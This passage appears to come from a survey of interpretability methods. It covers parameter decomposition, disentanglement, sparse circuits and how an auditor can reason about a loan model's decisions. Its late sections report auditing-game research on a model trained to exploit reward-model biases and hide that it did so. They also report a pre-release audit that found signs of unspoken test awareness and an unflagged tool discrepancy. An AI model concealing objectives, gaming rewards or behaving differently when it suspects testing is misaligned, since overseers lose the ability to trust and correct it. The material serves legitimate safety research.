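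Every matrix can be split into pieces in infinitely many ways, so the method needs criteria for choosing among them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) gives three: the pieces must add up to the original weights, as few pieces as possible should be needed on any input, and each piece should be as simple as possible.

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared earlier in 2025. It estimated each component's effect on the output to decide which components were needed for each input. Shi and colleagues report that APD recovered the correct mechanisms in toy models whose mechanisms researchers already knew, including models with superposition and with mechanisms spread over several layers. However, APD required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings.

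Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) reduced both problems. It splits each matrix into pieces of the form u vᵀ, called subcomponents, and trains a second network to predict each one's importance for the current input on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, it multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1, and requires the output to stay nearly the same. A subcomponent with importance 1 therefore stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 may have any strength from zero to full.

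This test is stricter than removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once. A decomposition could pass the weaker test by having one subcomponent for each training text that reproduced the model's output on that text alone, but it would then be just a table of stored answers. Under the stricter test, subcomponents made for other texts would often be present too and would spoil the output.

### VPD and a small language model

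*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, Goodfire, 2026) extended this approach to a complete language model. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the multipliers that damage the output most and trains the decomposition to withstand them. It adds a penalty on subcomponents that are needed often.

The model had four layers and about 67 million parameters. Braun and colleagues decomposed all its weight matrices except those that convert tokens to vectors and back. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 were live, and an average of 205 were needed at each token position.

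They measured the drop in performance as the rise in prediction error. They also compared each result with how well the original model predicted text after a given share of its training.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss (nats per token) | Equivalent share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Those needed, and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
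| Only those needed | 2.94–3.02 | 8–12% |

The range in the last row depends on how the researchers treat subcomponents of low importance. At these losses, the typical probability of the correct next token is about 21–27% lower than in the original model. Measured in lost training, the drop in performance is similar to that from the SAE for GPT-4, which replaced only one layer. VPD replaced every layer, but in a far smaller model.

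The decomposition is less reliable when removals are chosen to change the output as much as possible. Braun and colleagues searched for combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents whose full or partial removal would have the largest effect. On a measure that is 0 when output probabilities are identical, the difference was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. Removing some supposedly unneeded subcomponents together can therefore change the output a great deal. Braun and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such a search is desirable, because the search can also exploit random interference between unused parts. They have no firm answer to how much resistance is enough.

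### The princess and her crown

An example from the same model shows why this matters for circuits. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues first looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that could predict "her" with everything else removed. They found six, which alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895.

These six subcomponents are simple to interpret. Some carry the information that the princess is female to the next token, while others respond to "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. But when the researchers put back the other subcomponents in amounts chosen to do the most damage, the probability of the right word fell below 0.0005. The six could produce the right word but could not suppress the parts of the model that favoured other words.

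A search that accounted for such interference kept 150 subcomponents, but the worst case still lowered the probability to 0.443. The two main pathways remained. Removing one subcomponent of the first pathway from the original model changed the model's top prediction to "his". One subcomponent on that pathway responded both to text about women and to unrelated text, particularly scientific writing, so the decomposition did not separate every mixture.

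Braun and colleagues suspect that much circuit research has the same problem, because it tests a circuit only with everything else removed. A circuit that passes this test may be a small part of what the model does.

VPD can also split attention layers, which the original attribution graphs treat as fixed. Attention layers consist of several heads that move information in parallel, and researchers usually study one head at a time. In the second layer, Braun and colleagues found two subcomponents that directed attention to recent tokens across several heads. Removing one of them greatly reduced that attention, while removing other subcomponents had little effect.

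They also edited a subcomponent that was active at the start of emoticons so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, but fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects. They had picked this task because a few subcomponents seemed specific to emoticons, so the result is weak evidence of how easy other edits would be.

### Comparing the methods

| | SAEs | Cross-layer transcoders | VPD |
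|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A direction in a layer's activations | A latent that reads at one layer and writes to several | A simple piece of one weight matrix |
| Left unexplained | How latents produce one another, and the reconstruction error | How attention patterns form, and the error nodes | How subcomponents combine inside neurons, and the effects of those marked unneeded |
| Tested by intervention | Effects of chosen latents on the output | Steps in selected prompts | A few predictions, attention patterns and one edit |
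| Scale reached | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67 million parameters |

Braun and colleagues compared VPD with both kinds of transcoder on their small model. When they trained each method in its usual way, VPD predicted text better for a given number of active units. This advantage disappeared when they trained the methods for the same objectives, although VPD did better than the transcoders on objectives it had not been trained for. VPD's units and the transcoders' units were about equally easy to interpret.

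VPD had a clearer advantage on splitting. When the researchers increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed roughly constant, at 6,500 to 7,000 (counted slightly differently from above). Transcoders used more latents whenever more were available. We would expect a stable count if a model has a fixed set of parts, but it doesn't prove that the method found the right ones.

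VPD's graphs are also incomplete explanations. They show how strongly one subcomponent affected another on a given prompt, but not the rule that determined the effect, so nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone.

In a post also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers call the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. A comment on the post points out that the method would struggle to separate circuits that are all used on every token, since it depends on different inputs needing different parts. Shi and colleagues report that, as of September 2026, parameter decomposition had reached only models of about 100 million parameters, and no outside group had audited it. The Gemma 2 models that have public SAEs are roughly 30 to 400 times larger than the model Goodfire decomposed.

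## Can a network be trained so that its features stay separate?

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and parameter decomposition are all attempts to separate what training has mixed together in a finished network. Researchers have also tried to prevent the mixing by changing the training. Much of the early work used simple images, because experimenters knew what the separate features in them should be.

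### One variable for each factor

Suppose a program draws shapes after choosing a size, a hue and a position independently. Researchers call these choices factors of variation. A network has a disentangled representation of the images if changing one factor changes only one of the numbers the network uses to describe an image. In the unsupervised version of the problem, researchers train the network on the images without giving it the factors.

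The β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, is an autoencoder with a short list of latent variables, often about ten. For each image x, the encoder gives each latent variable a mean μ and a spread σ. The decoder receives a random draw z from bell curves with those means and spreads, and tries to rebuild the image. Training maximises the average of

log p(x | z) − β × KL(q(z | x), p(z)).

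The first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds the image. The second measures how far the encoder's bell curves are from a fixed standard of independent variables with mean 0 and spread 1. Each latent variable adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) to this distance. A variable that doesn't depend on the image can keep μ = 0 and σ = 1 and add nothing, while one with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.1 adds about 2.3. Setting β above 1 increases the penalty for carrying information about the image and pushes the variables towards independence. The hope was that the network would then represent each independent factor with its own variable.

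### Why images alone are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can achieve this for arbitrary data without further assumptions. Their proof takes independent, continuously varying factors and constructs a second set of variables that mixes all of them:

1. Convert each factor to its percentile, so that a size of 0.84 means "larger than 84% of shapes".
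2. Convert each percentile to the matching point on a bell curve. Together, the factors now form a round cloud that looks the same from every direction.
3. Rotate the cloud so that every new axis mixes all the old ones.
4. Convert the new coordinates back to percentiles, and then to the original scales.

With two factors and a rotation of 45 degrees, three images might look like this:

| Image | Size | Hue | New variable 1 | New variable 2 |
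|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| B (smaller) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C (different hue) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

Changing only the size or only the hue changes both new variables. But the new variables are independent of each other and have the same distribution as the old ones. A program that chose values for the new variables, converted them back to size and hue and drew the shape would therefore produce the same images, equally often, as a program that chose size and hue directly. A method given only the images cannot distinguish the two programs, so its representation must be entangled with respect to at least one program's variables.

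This difficulty resembles the one with the rotated features for French and legal text. There, sparsity can reveal the right axes, but the theorems on sparse codes assume that activations are simple sums of directions. The proof by Locatello and colleagues makes no such assumption about how factors combine to form an image. They point out that real images may have structure that a method could exploit, but the method would then depend on an assumption about that structure.

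### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues tested six existing methods by training models on seven sets of images, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each combination. They scored the resulting models, more than 12,000 in all, on six measures of disentanglement.

On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Because of the seed, runs with a poor setting often scored higher than runs with a good one.

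Without knowing the true factors, no one could tell which runs had turned out well, because all six measures require them. Reconstruction error and other scores that need no labels were not a reliable substitute. Choosing settings on one set of images and using them on another helped little. A model chosen this way did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in 59% of trials when the measure stayed the same, and in 55% when the measure changed too.

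Most of the penalties made the random draws z less correlated, but researchers usually use the means μ as the representation. The means generally became more correlated as the penalties grew stronger.

Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably help a classifier learn from fewer examples either. Since none of the methods reliably produced disentangled models, this is weak evidence about how useful a disentangled model would be. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, also reports that the measures are not always consistent about what counts as disentangled, which makes the scores uncertain.

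### Information that breaks the tie

One way to avoid the theorem's limit is to use pairs of images that are known to differ in exactly one factor. If images A and B are such a pair, the new variables in the table cannot be the right ones, because both variables change between A and B. Locatello and colleagues suggest getting such information from groups of images that share a factor, from the order of frames in a video, or from a learner that can act on its surroundings and observe what changes.

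Causal representation learning often relies on data in which someone has changed one factor on purpose. In a biology example described in an article from the University of Chicago's business school, Chicago Booth, researchers switched individual genes on or off in single cells and recorded the activity of the other genes. They trained a model to link each intervention to one hidden factor, with a penalty that kept the map of causes simple. Nobody can intervene as cleanly on most concepts in ordinary text, such as irony or legal relevance.

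Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, use labels instead. The first part of the network predicts concepts that people have labelled in the training data, and the second part makes the decision from those predictions alone. An observer can correct a concept that the network got wrong and see whether the decision changes.

The named concepts may still carry extra information, a problem known as concept leakage. Suppose a loan-screening network has a concept called "stable income". It gives applicants with stable incomes a value of 0.99 if they live in one district and 0.90 if they live in another. Both values correctly indicate a stable income, but if the second part approves only applicants above 0.95, its decisions about these applicants depend on their district. Training both parts together rewards such differences whenever they improve the decisions.

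Rounding each concept to yes or no closes this channel, but ten yes-or-no concepts allow only 1,024 different descriptions of an applicant, so the network may lose accuracy if the list omits something important. Training may also teach the network to report a concept wrongly for some applicants if this improves the decisions enough to outweigh the penalty. Even without leakage, the bottleneck does not reveal how the first part of the network recognises a stable income, which it might infer from the applicant's postcode.

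### Making transformers easier to read

Language models have no short list of factors to label, so researchers have tried to make their internal units simpler in general. Anthropic's softmax linear unit (SoLU), from 2022, was an early attempt. It replaces the activation function of an MLP layer with one that multiplies each neuron's value xᵢ by

e^xᵢ / (e^x₁ + e^x₂ + …).

If four neurons have the values 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first keeps about 3.8. If all four have the value 2, each keeps only 0.5. A feature spread over many neurons therefore shrinks, which favours giving each feature its own neuron.

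More neurons became easy to interpret. But the models performed well only with an extra step that rescaled the layer's output after the activation, and this step could amplify small values again. Anthropic's researchers concluded that some features had probably remained spread over many neurons at low values, where people inspecting strong activations would miss them.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the network's connections instead. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The models started dense and usually reached their final sparsity halfway through training. In the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model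 from spreading a concept over many neurons.

To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they trained a set of on-off switches for the model's nodes, such as neurons and attention channels. A switched-off node stays at its average activation. The training minimised both task errors and the number of nodes left on.

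The circuits were about 16 times smaller than equally accurate circuits from a dense model that predicted code about as well. They could do the tasks on their own, and switching off their few nodes in the full model severely damaged its performance on those tasks.

### A circuit with nine connections

In one task, the model must close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit that does this has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and Gao and colleagues describe all of them.

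Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. If the copied value is positive, the model closes the string with a double mark, and if it is negative, the model uses a single one.

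The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections are not used in this task. When the researchers checked what the nodes respond to across all the training data, only some had a single meaning.

The researchers also predicted errors from a second circuit, whose task is to detect whether a list in the code is inside another list. An attention head does this by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If each bracket counts as 1, two brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two in 200 give 0.01. They therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could also make the sparse model close a simple list as if it were nested.

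The explanation predicted mistakes on a new kind of input, which is a harder test than describing the examples it came from. However, the team studied only three circuits, chosen by hand because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work.

### The price of sparse weights

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because current chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered weights do not form such blocks. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

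Size is another obstacle. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge in November 2026. In more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models.

The circuits also passed a fairly lenient test, since holding every other node at its average removes the interference that those nodes normally cause. The six-part circuit for "The princess lost her" had looked complete under similar conditions but failed when the rest of the model returned. Gao and colleagues found it much harder to preserve performance when they replaced the other nodes' values with ones from random training texts.

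OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes either finding more efficient ways to train sparse models or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. The team has begun work on the second approach by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with simple maps called bridges that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

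Two studies from 2026 build on this work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in a dense model. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* uses transformers with about 416 million weights to study how sparsity affects claims about circuits. Its sparsest models keep one weight in ten, so they are much less sparse than OpenAI's sparsest.

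### Two networks that draw the same skull

All these methods add a penalty, a label or a constraint to ordinary training. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that ordinary training itself causes much of the disorder, because it optimizes directly for a fixed objective.

Their evidence comes from very small networks that each draw one picture. The network receives a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every pixel. Each hidden neuron's activations across all the pixels also form a picture.

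One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and an evolutionary algorithm bred new ones from them. Over many generations, this produced a picture of a skull that nobody had set out to draw. Kumar and colleagues then took a network with the same layers, gave it new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

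In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the final layer. Changing one weight in the evolved network might widen the mouth or close an eye, while changing one in the trained network distorts the picture in ways that make no sense.

Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what should be one concept, such as the shape shared by both halves of the face, and entangled because things that should vary independently affect one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation.

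The proposed explanation for the difference is the order in which features were learned. The skull's ancestors became symmetric long before they looked like a skull, so later changes built on that symmetry. In an earlier study, networks that evolved directly towards a Picbreeder image were also larger than the originals. This suggests that having a fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

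### How far the skull generalises

Training a network to reproduce one picture does little to make it learn the picture's symmetry. The network is given the right colour for every pixel, so it can learn the two halves separately without losing accuracy. A language model is trained on many examples of the same pattern and has to handle new ones, so a shared rule helps it more. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might unify the separately learned parts, but they expect the problem to persist wherever data are scarce.

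Their evidence from language models is consistent with both readings. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate procedures for each. GPT-4 added up both correctly, but it may have learned either one general procedure or enough separate ones to cover the cases people try. Three trials of each question are not enough to show which, and wrong answers can have many other causes.

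The choice of pictures also favours the evolved networks. Visitors to Picbreeder selected images by eye, and every target in the comparison came from a network that already generated it in an orderly way. There may be no network that can generate a photograph that way.

Another objection is that the trained network might look orderly along axes other than its neurons. Kumar and colleagues looked along the directions of greatest variation and also changed the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered and the evolved one did not. A simple rotation therefore probably doesn't explain the disorder, though a more complicated code could.

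Later experiments show that gradient descent can produce more orderly networks. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the unusual wiring of a Picbreeder network, reset its other weights and retrained it. The retrained network was partly orderly, with many symmetric neurons. They also started from a dense network and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, which left 343 of 5,477 weights and a clearer structure. Three standard methods that removed as many weights did not produce this structure. The network also needed the right number of layers.

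Do and colleagues measured order as the share of an AI model's weights that they could change slightly while the model still recognised the object. This measure is imperfect because it also counts weights that do almost nothing. Still, their results fit with those from the retrained InceptionV1, where changes to the architecture made neurons much easier to interpret.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training objective instead. They trained a small autoencoder to compress the main network's activations, and trained the main network to do its task while keeping those activations easy to compress. They updated the autoencoder only on the activations it already reconstructed best, so that it would not adapt to the irregular ones. The resulting network, still trained by gradient descent, drew a Picbreeder butterfly and had visibly more regular neurons.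 Two members of the team, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, were also among the four people behind the skull comparison.

They also tested a small transformer on division modulo 97. Such a network typically memorises its training examples first and learns to solve new ones much later. Combined with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the new method reduced the median number of steps the transformer needed to learn to solve new examples by a factor of about 12. That count excludes the work of training the autoencoder.

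However, a network that is easy to compress doesn't necessarily keep its features separate. Kumar and colleagues themselves warned that the most compact description of a skull might have no separate part for winking or for opening the mouth.

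## What can an auditor conclude about a model's decision?

Auditors rarely decide how developers train a model, so they have to work with whatever mixture of features training produced. Suppose a bank uses a network to screen loan applications. The form doesn't ask for ethnicity, but the network rejects an unusually high share of applicants from one ethnic group. An auditor suspects the network infers ethnicity from entries such as surname and neighbourhood, then counts it against the applicant. The rejection rate alone isn't enough to confirm this, because applicants from that group might also have lower incomes or larger debts.

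### Six claims about a feature

The auditor could train a probe, look for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent, switch off a direction or trace a circuit. People can easily read too much into a success with any of these methods, so Shi and colleagues separate six claims someone might make about a feature. The table applies these claims to the loan model.

| Claim | Meaning for the loan model | Test |
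|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations carry some information about ethnicity | A decoder predicts ethnicity better than a guess made without the activations |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder can read ethnicity accurately | The decoder's error stays within a limit fixed in advance |
| 3. Identification | The auditor has found the network's own direction for ethnicity | The activations determine the direction, apart from its sign and scale |
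| 4. Substitution | The recovered features contain what later layers need | Decisions stay the same when a reconstruction replaces the activations |
| 5. Causal use | Ethnicity affects decisions by the route the auditor claims | Changing the feature changes decisions through that route |
| 6. Faithful explanation | The auditor's account describes the computation | The account predicts the results of changes that the auditor did not use to construct it |

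Claims lower in the table are more demanding, but they don't always imply the ones above them. For example, a reconstruction can preserve every decision even if its latents are not the network's own features.

### What a probe shows

Suppose the auditor has 2,000 past applications, half of them from the group, and knows each applicant's ethnicity from another source. The auditor trains a linear probe on the activations for some of them and tests it on the rest. If the probe is right 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, the activations carry information about ethnicity. This establishes the first claim, and also the second if 90% meets the auditor's standard.

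But the network may only be passing on what was in the application. A network with random weights would also pass on some information about surnames. Shi and colleagues describe such a control from Karvonen and colleagues' work on chess models. Probes on a model with random weights scored 0.89 out of 1 at detecting whether a player could still castle, because castling rights correlate with the move number and the form of the game record.

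Another control tested SAE latents from an early layer, where probes find little information about the board. The latents seemed to reconstruct the board with a score of 0.52, but this fell to 0.01 when the researchers masked pieces on their starting squares. Shi and colleagues found no equivalent masking test in the usual benchmarks for language models. The loan auditor could at least run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and on the application itself.

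If the probe fails, ethnicity may still be present in a form that only a non-linear decoder can read.

### What a latent shows

The auditor next trains an SAE and finds a latent that fires almost only on applicants from the group. The latent's direction is a candidate for the network's ethnicity direction. To support the third claim, the auditor would also need evidence that the direction is not an artifact of this SAE. They could, for example, check whether it reappears in SAEs trained from independent starting points.

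Choosing the latent closest to the probe's direction can mislead an auditor. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* found that, in a published SAE for GPT-2 small, a few latents were each the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts.

Absorption could lead an auditor to wrongly rule out ethnicity as a factor in a refusal. Suppose the latent fires on 300 of the 1,000 applicants from the group, while latents for particular surnames and neighbourhoods have absorbed its role for the other 700. Every example that activates the latent looks right, but its inactivity for a refused applicant doesn't show that ethnicity played no part. The auditor should also examine members of the group for whom the latent is inactive, and check which other latents write along the probe's direction.

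The latent's description may be wrong too. Researchers call a convincing but mistaken reading of a network an interpretability illusion. Shi and colleagues recount a 2021 study in which Bolukbasi and colleagues gave sentences from four collections of text to BERT, an early Google language model. For each number in BERT's final activation vector, they collected the sentences that gave it the highest values and asked people to look for a pattern. One number got three confident but incompatible descriptions, each from a different collection.

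People also found patterns in 82% of the sets of sentences furthest along random directions, almost the same as the 80% for BERT's own axes. They found patterns in only 14% of sets of sentences chosen at random. Similar sentences tend to lie near each other in activation space, so the sentences furthest along any direction often have something in common.

A latent that seems to represent ethnicity in one city's applications might respond to something else in another city's. Testing the latent on applications from elsewhere could show that the ethnicity description is wrong. If the description passes the test, the auditor still doesn't know whether the network uses the latent.

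### What switching it off shows

Before intervening on single latents, the auditor can test the fourth claim by replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The auditor has to count changed decisions separately for the group, because even if 98% of 10,000 decisions stay the same, all 200 that change could come from a group of 500, which would be 40% of its members.

The auditor then removes the suspected ethnicity direction. If the network now approves many applicants from the group whom it had refused, and its other decisions hardly change, the direction probably contributed to those refusals. It may not represent only ethnicity, though. If the group earns less on average, a direction calculated from the difference between the groups' average activations will include some information about income. Comparing applicants with the same income and debts would help to separate the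 effect of ethnicity from that of income.

The auditor also shouldn't judge the removal only by the probe that selected the latents. One standard SAE benchmark does this when testing whether switching off a few latents removes an unwanted cue. Chanin's 2026 audit of that benchmark included an artificial dictionary with the exact directions and strengths of a quarter of the true features. The benchmark ranked this dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

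A feature spread over several units can also escape this test. Suppose the network approves applications with a score above 0, and one applicant's income and debts contribute +1. The network infers ethnicity from the surname and, separately, from the neighbourhood, and each route contributes −2:

| Routes switched off | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | Refuse |
| Surname | −1 | Refuse |
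| Neighbourhood | −1 | Refuse |
| Both | +1 | Approve |

An auditor who switches off one route at a time and looks only at decisions will conclude that neither route matters. Here, the auditor could find the effect by looking at the scores. But if the same −4 were split evenly across 40 latents, switching off any one of them would change the score by only 0.1, and the auditor might dismiss every change as noise.

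### Interventions that create a new route

Changing a network's value along a direction can also affect a decision in a way that never happens in ordinary use. Suppose the network stores ethnicity along direction A, with a value of 1 for one group and −1 for everyone else. Later layers don't read A, but they do read a perpendicular direction, B, which is 0 for all ordinary applicants. Ethnicity therefore has no effect on decisions.

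The auditor mistakes the diagonal between A and B, (0.71, 0.71), for the ethnicity direction. The mistake is easy to make because a probe along the diagonal separates the groups perfectly, giving 0.71 for one and −0.71 for the other. To test the direction, the auditor takes an applicant from the group, at (1, 0), and replaces the diagonal part of the activation with that of an applicant at (−1, 0). This shifts the activation by (−1, −1), to (0, −1).

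B is now −1, so the decision may change, even though B was 0 for both applicants. Switching off the diagonal would also change B, because it moves (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5). An auditor could find the mistake by changing A and B separately, since changing A has no effect and B never differs between the groups.

A successful intervention may show only that a direction can change the output, not that the network normally uses it. Shi and colleagues note that Engels and colleagues interpreted their experiments on weekday circles this way, as evidence that the circle is sufficient for the effect but not that the model computes with it.

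### What a traced circuit shows

Suppose the auditor traces some refusals and finds that the surname activates an ethnicity latent, which lowers the applicant's score. If this account is right, a different surname on an otherwise identical application should raise the score by about as much as the traced route lowered it. Changing the surname should make much less difference when the latent is held at a fixed value. If such predictions hold for applicants whose decisions the auditor didn't use to draw the circuit, they support the sixth claim for applicants of that kind.

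The circuit might still leave out a second route through the neighbourhood or through the error nodes of an attribution graph. It also explains only the kinds of refusal that the auditor traced.

An auditor can change a surname and see whether the decision changes. This gives good evidence about the surname's effect and requires no access to the network's internals. Internal methods are more useful when many entries together reveal ethnicity and the auditor doesn't know which ones to change.

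### Searching for a hidden objective

The loan auditor knows what to look for, whereas an auditing game tests whether auditors can find a problem without being told what it is. Researchers train a model to have a hidden objective, then ask others to discover it.

In a 2025 study of this kind, Marks and colleagues gave a model to four teams. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the objective, using methods that included SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke unusual behaviour. The fourth team could only chat with the model and did not find the objective.

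*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, acquired its objective. It was first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which are models that score answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as an aversion to recommending a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was exploiting them.

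The SAEs helped auditors partly by leading them back to the training data. In later experiments, Bricken and colleagues used AI agents as auditors. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on data without the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful SAE may have been mainly an elaborate way to search for incriminating text. An auditor may not have the relevant data, and a model could acquire an objective that no single document describes.

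### Putting activations into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic therefore developed the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation vector in ordinary text instead of a list of latents. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

- The **verbalizer** receives an activation vector in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
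- The **reconstructor** reads only this description and tries to rebuild the vector. It uses the model's layers up to the one that produced the vector, followed by a trained linear map and a constant.

Training minimises the average of |h − h′|², where h is the original vector, scaled to length 1, and h′ is the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, while the verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

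This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. To make the text readable from the start, both parts were first trained on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when asked what a language model would be thinking about at a given point. A penalty kept the verbalizer from drifting too far. Variance explained was about 0.3–0.4 after this first stage and later rose to 0.6–0.8.

### Claude Opus 4.6 before release

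Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One answer was in Russian, and the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian answer. The researchers suspected that some training examples combined a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data.

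In another case, the model had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this explanation by showing that latents for "ends with 91" were active before the tool returned its result.

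The researchers also used the NLA to look for signs that the model recognised safety tests without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the NLA's description of any sampled token indicated awareness of a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. They also flagged 26% of transcripts from a standard coding benchmark and under 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

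Nobody can check these figures against a record of what the model recognised, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether they changed as expected. The figures rose when the researchers added a direction associated with being tested and fell when the researchers subtracted it. More realistic prompts produced equal or lower figures in all eleven evaluations, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

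These results support comparisons between conditions. But the 26% figure doesn't measure how confident the model was, and it depends on the choice to sample 50 tokens. The method can also miss awareness that the model states outright. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model stated its suspicion more often than the NLA detected any. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to a written suspicion didn't mention it.

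### Why a fluent explanation may be false

The verbalizer is a full language model, so it can add plausible details that the activation doesn't contain. Some descriptions quoted phrases that appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this problem in several ways:

- They compared claims about the text with the text itself. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the resulting accuracy for Opus 4.6 as 64% for claims about themes, 28% for claims about named people and things, and 24% for details.
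- They removed claims one at a time. Removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to judge single claims.
- They compared descriptions of nearby tokens. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.
- They looked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, changing their order and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the meaning of the text.

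The researchers also edited descriptions to test their effect on the model. In one experiment, the system prompt said that even numbers were rewarded, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. They changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description of one token, rebuilt vectors from both versions and added the difference between the vectors to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a change in a random direction.

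This is causal evidence that the description captured something about the reward, since the edit did not tell the model to choose an odd number. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

Checks against the text are also limited because an auditor mostly wants to know about the model's reasoning, and claims about reasoning cannot be compared with a source in the same way. The researchers advise looking for recurring themes and confirming them with other methods.

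An outside experiment shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee reliable descriptions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, and started one with descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, this NLA explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one that started normally. But another Claude model, comparing its claims with the text, still rated 99.3% of them implausible. Even in the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

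One possible reason is that a few true words account for most of the score. The false descriptions usually still named the last token correctly. An NLA that started with only the final paragraph of each normal description, which concerns that token, explained 67% of the variance. The other paragraphs could therefore be wrong without much effect on the score. The experiment used a small model and relatively little data, so the proportions may differ for Claude.

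### Results on the auditing game

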